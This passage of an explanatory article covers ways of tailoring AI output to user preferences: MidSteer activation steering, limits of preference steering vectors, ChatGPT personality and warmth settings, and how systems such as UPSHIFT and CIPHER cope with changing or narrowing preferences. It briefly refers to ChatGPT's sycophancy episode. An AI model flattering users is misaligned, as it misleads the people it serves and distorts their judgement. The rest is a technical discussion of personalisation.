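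These side effects resemble those of an entangled slider. MidSteer tries to avoid them by looking for the smallest change that does the job. If $X$ is the activations, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ mark whether the unwanted and the wanted concept are present, it chooses the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert AX+b-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(AX+b,\,Z_1)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,\,Z_2).$$

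The constraint makes the activations vary with the unwanted concept as they previously varied with the wanted one. At strength 5, this method reduced toxicity by about a quarter and left the score for unrelated content at 8.48.

MidSteer also avoids a side effect of standard steering in image models. When the researchers steered a model from horses to motorcycles, the standard method also turned requested motorcycles into horses, because it uses a reflection, which works in both directions. MidSteer changed the horses and left the motorcycles alone. When the goal was to replace violence with peace, MidSteer removed more of the violence than standard steering at the same strength, but it also changed the pictures more overall.

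Gaintseva and colleagues estimated their correction from 1,000 examples for each concept and 50,000 general ones. The general examples could serve every user, but few people could supply 1,000 examples of a personal preference.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) describes vectors made for 36 writing preferences. Bullet points and a formal tone worked well in both of the small models tested, whereas rhyme and screenplay format worked badly. Many vectors that worked on simple questions had a weaker effect on summaries and emails. People also have several preferences at once, but when up to four vectors were combined, each preference became less noticeable, and none of the four ways of combining them solved this. Someone who wants formal, brief replies with the occasional simile may get better results by asking for them in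 a prompt.

### Settings as an alternative

Users can also tell a chatbot once how it should behave. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised people more control, and ChatGPT now has a menu of personalities. OpenAI lists six besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025, the company added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can raise or lower each setting or leave it at the default.

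Seven personalities and four three-way settings give $7\times3^4=567$ combinations, or about nine bits of information. Hundreds of ratings could convey much more, but the user chooses each setting deliberately and can see it on the screen. The settings also separate qualities that a thumbs-up rates together. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that lowering warmth should make the tone more neutral while keeping replies just as long and complete. Someone who dislikes gushing can therefore say so without appearing to ask for shorter answers.

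The menu covers only preferences that the company thought of. It has no setting for someone who likes to see a derivation before an intuitive explanation. That person can write a custom instruction, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes as a way to tell ChatGPT what to know about the user and how to respond. But they first have to notice the preference and put it into words.

Settings also help only the people who use them, and Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, believes that most people have never opened these ChatGPT settings. Even for people who do use them, OpenAI says the chosen personality doesn't apply to emails, code or other things they ask ChatGPT to create, which follow the request and its context instead.

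### When a remembered preference gets in the way

Learned preferences can save people the most effort on repeated tasks with stable requirements, such as a weekly report. CIPHER's results on emails suggest that the saving could be large. Relying on learned preferences is riskier when someone's wishes change, and none of these experiments followed real people long enough for that to happen.

Changing preferences are difficult for UPSHIFT because its average gives all conversations equal weight. Suppose Alice wanted longer replies in 60 conversations and has wanted shorter ones in the 20 since. The average still points towards longer replies at half its original strength, since $(60-20)/80=0.5$, and it would take another 40 conversations in which she wants shorter replies to bring it to zero. The program could adapt faster by using only the latest 20 conversations, but it would then have less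 evidence. In the earlier example, the random part of the average would have a length of $5/\sqrt{20}\approx1.1$, more than the preference itself.

CIPHER can adapt faster in principle, because a single edit produces a new description. But it retrieves old descriptions from similar tasks regardless of their age, so last year's preference for emojis may return whenever Alice writes the same kind of email. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can change over time, but their simulated user's preferences never changed.

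Learning a person's preferences can also narrow what they see. Maerten and colleagues ran their picture loop twice for the same users to check that it wasn't following random variation. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fig trees and trailing plants. For one user, both runs moved the scene into a "mystical forest", which nobody had requested. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the model has learned a stable taste. The agreement also suggests that this user would keep getting the same kind of picture.

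A personal default like this could still make different people's pictures less alike, because people can express more of their individual tastes when it takes less effort. But each person might see less variety than before. If the system then learned from their ratings of those pictures, it would be unlikely to discover what else they like. It could occasionally show an unfamiliar option, as Bayesian optimisation does, but the user would dislike some of those pictures.

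People can correct such mistakes only if they know what the system has learned. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override the personality the user has selected. Someone who chose Quirky could then get solemn answers without knowing why.

CIPHER's written descriptions are much easier to inspect than a reward model or a steering vector. In one test, the simulated user wanted movie reviews summarised as direct, concise questions and answers. After 199 rounds, CIPHER had learned "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". A real user could read this and delete the word "whimsical". If the same mistake were part of a steering vector, the user would have to notice that the replies had become oddly playful and guess the cause. They could then turn the vector down, but that would also weaken the correct preferences.
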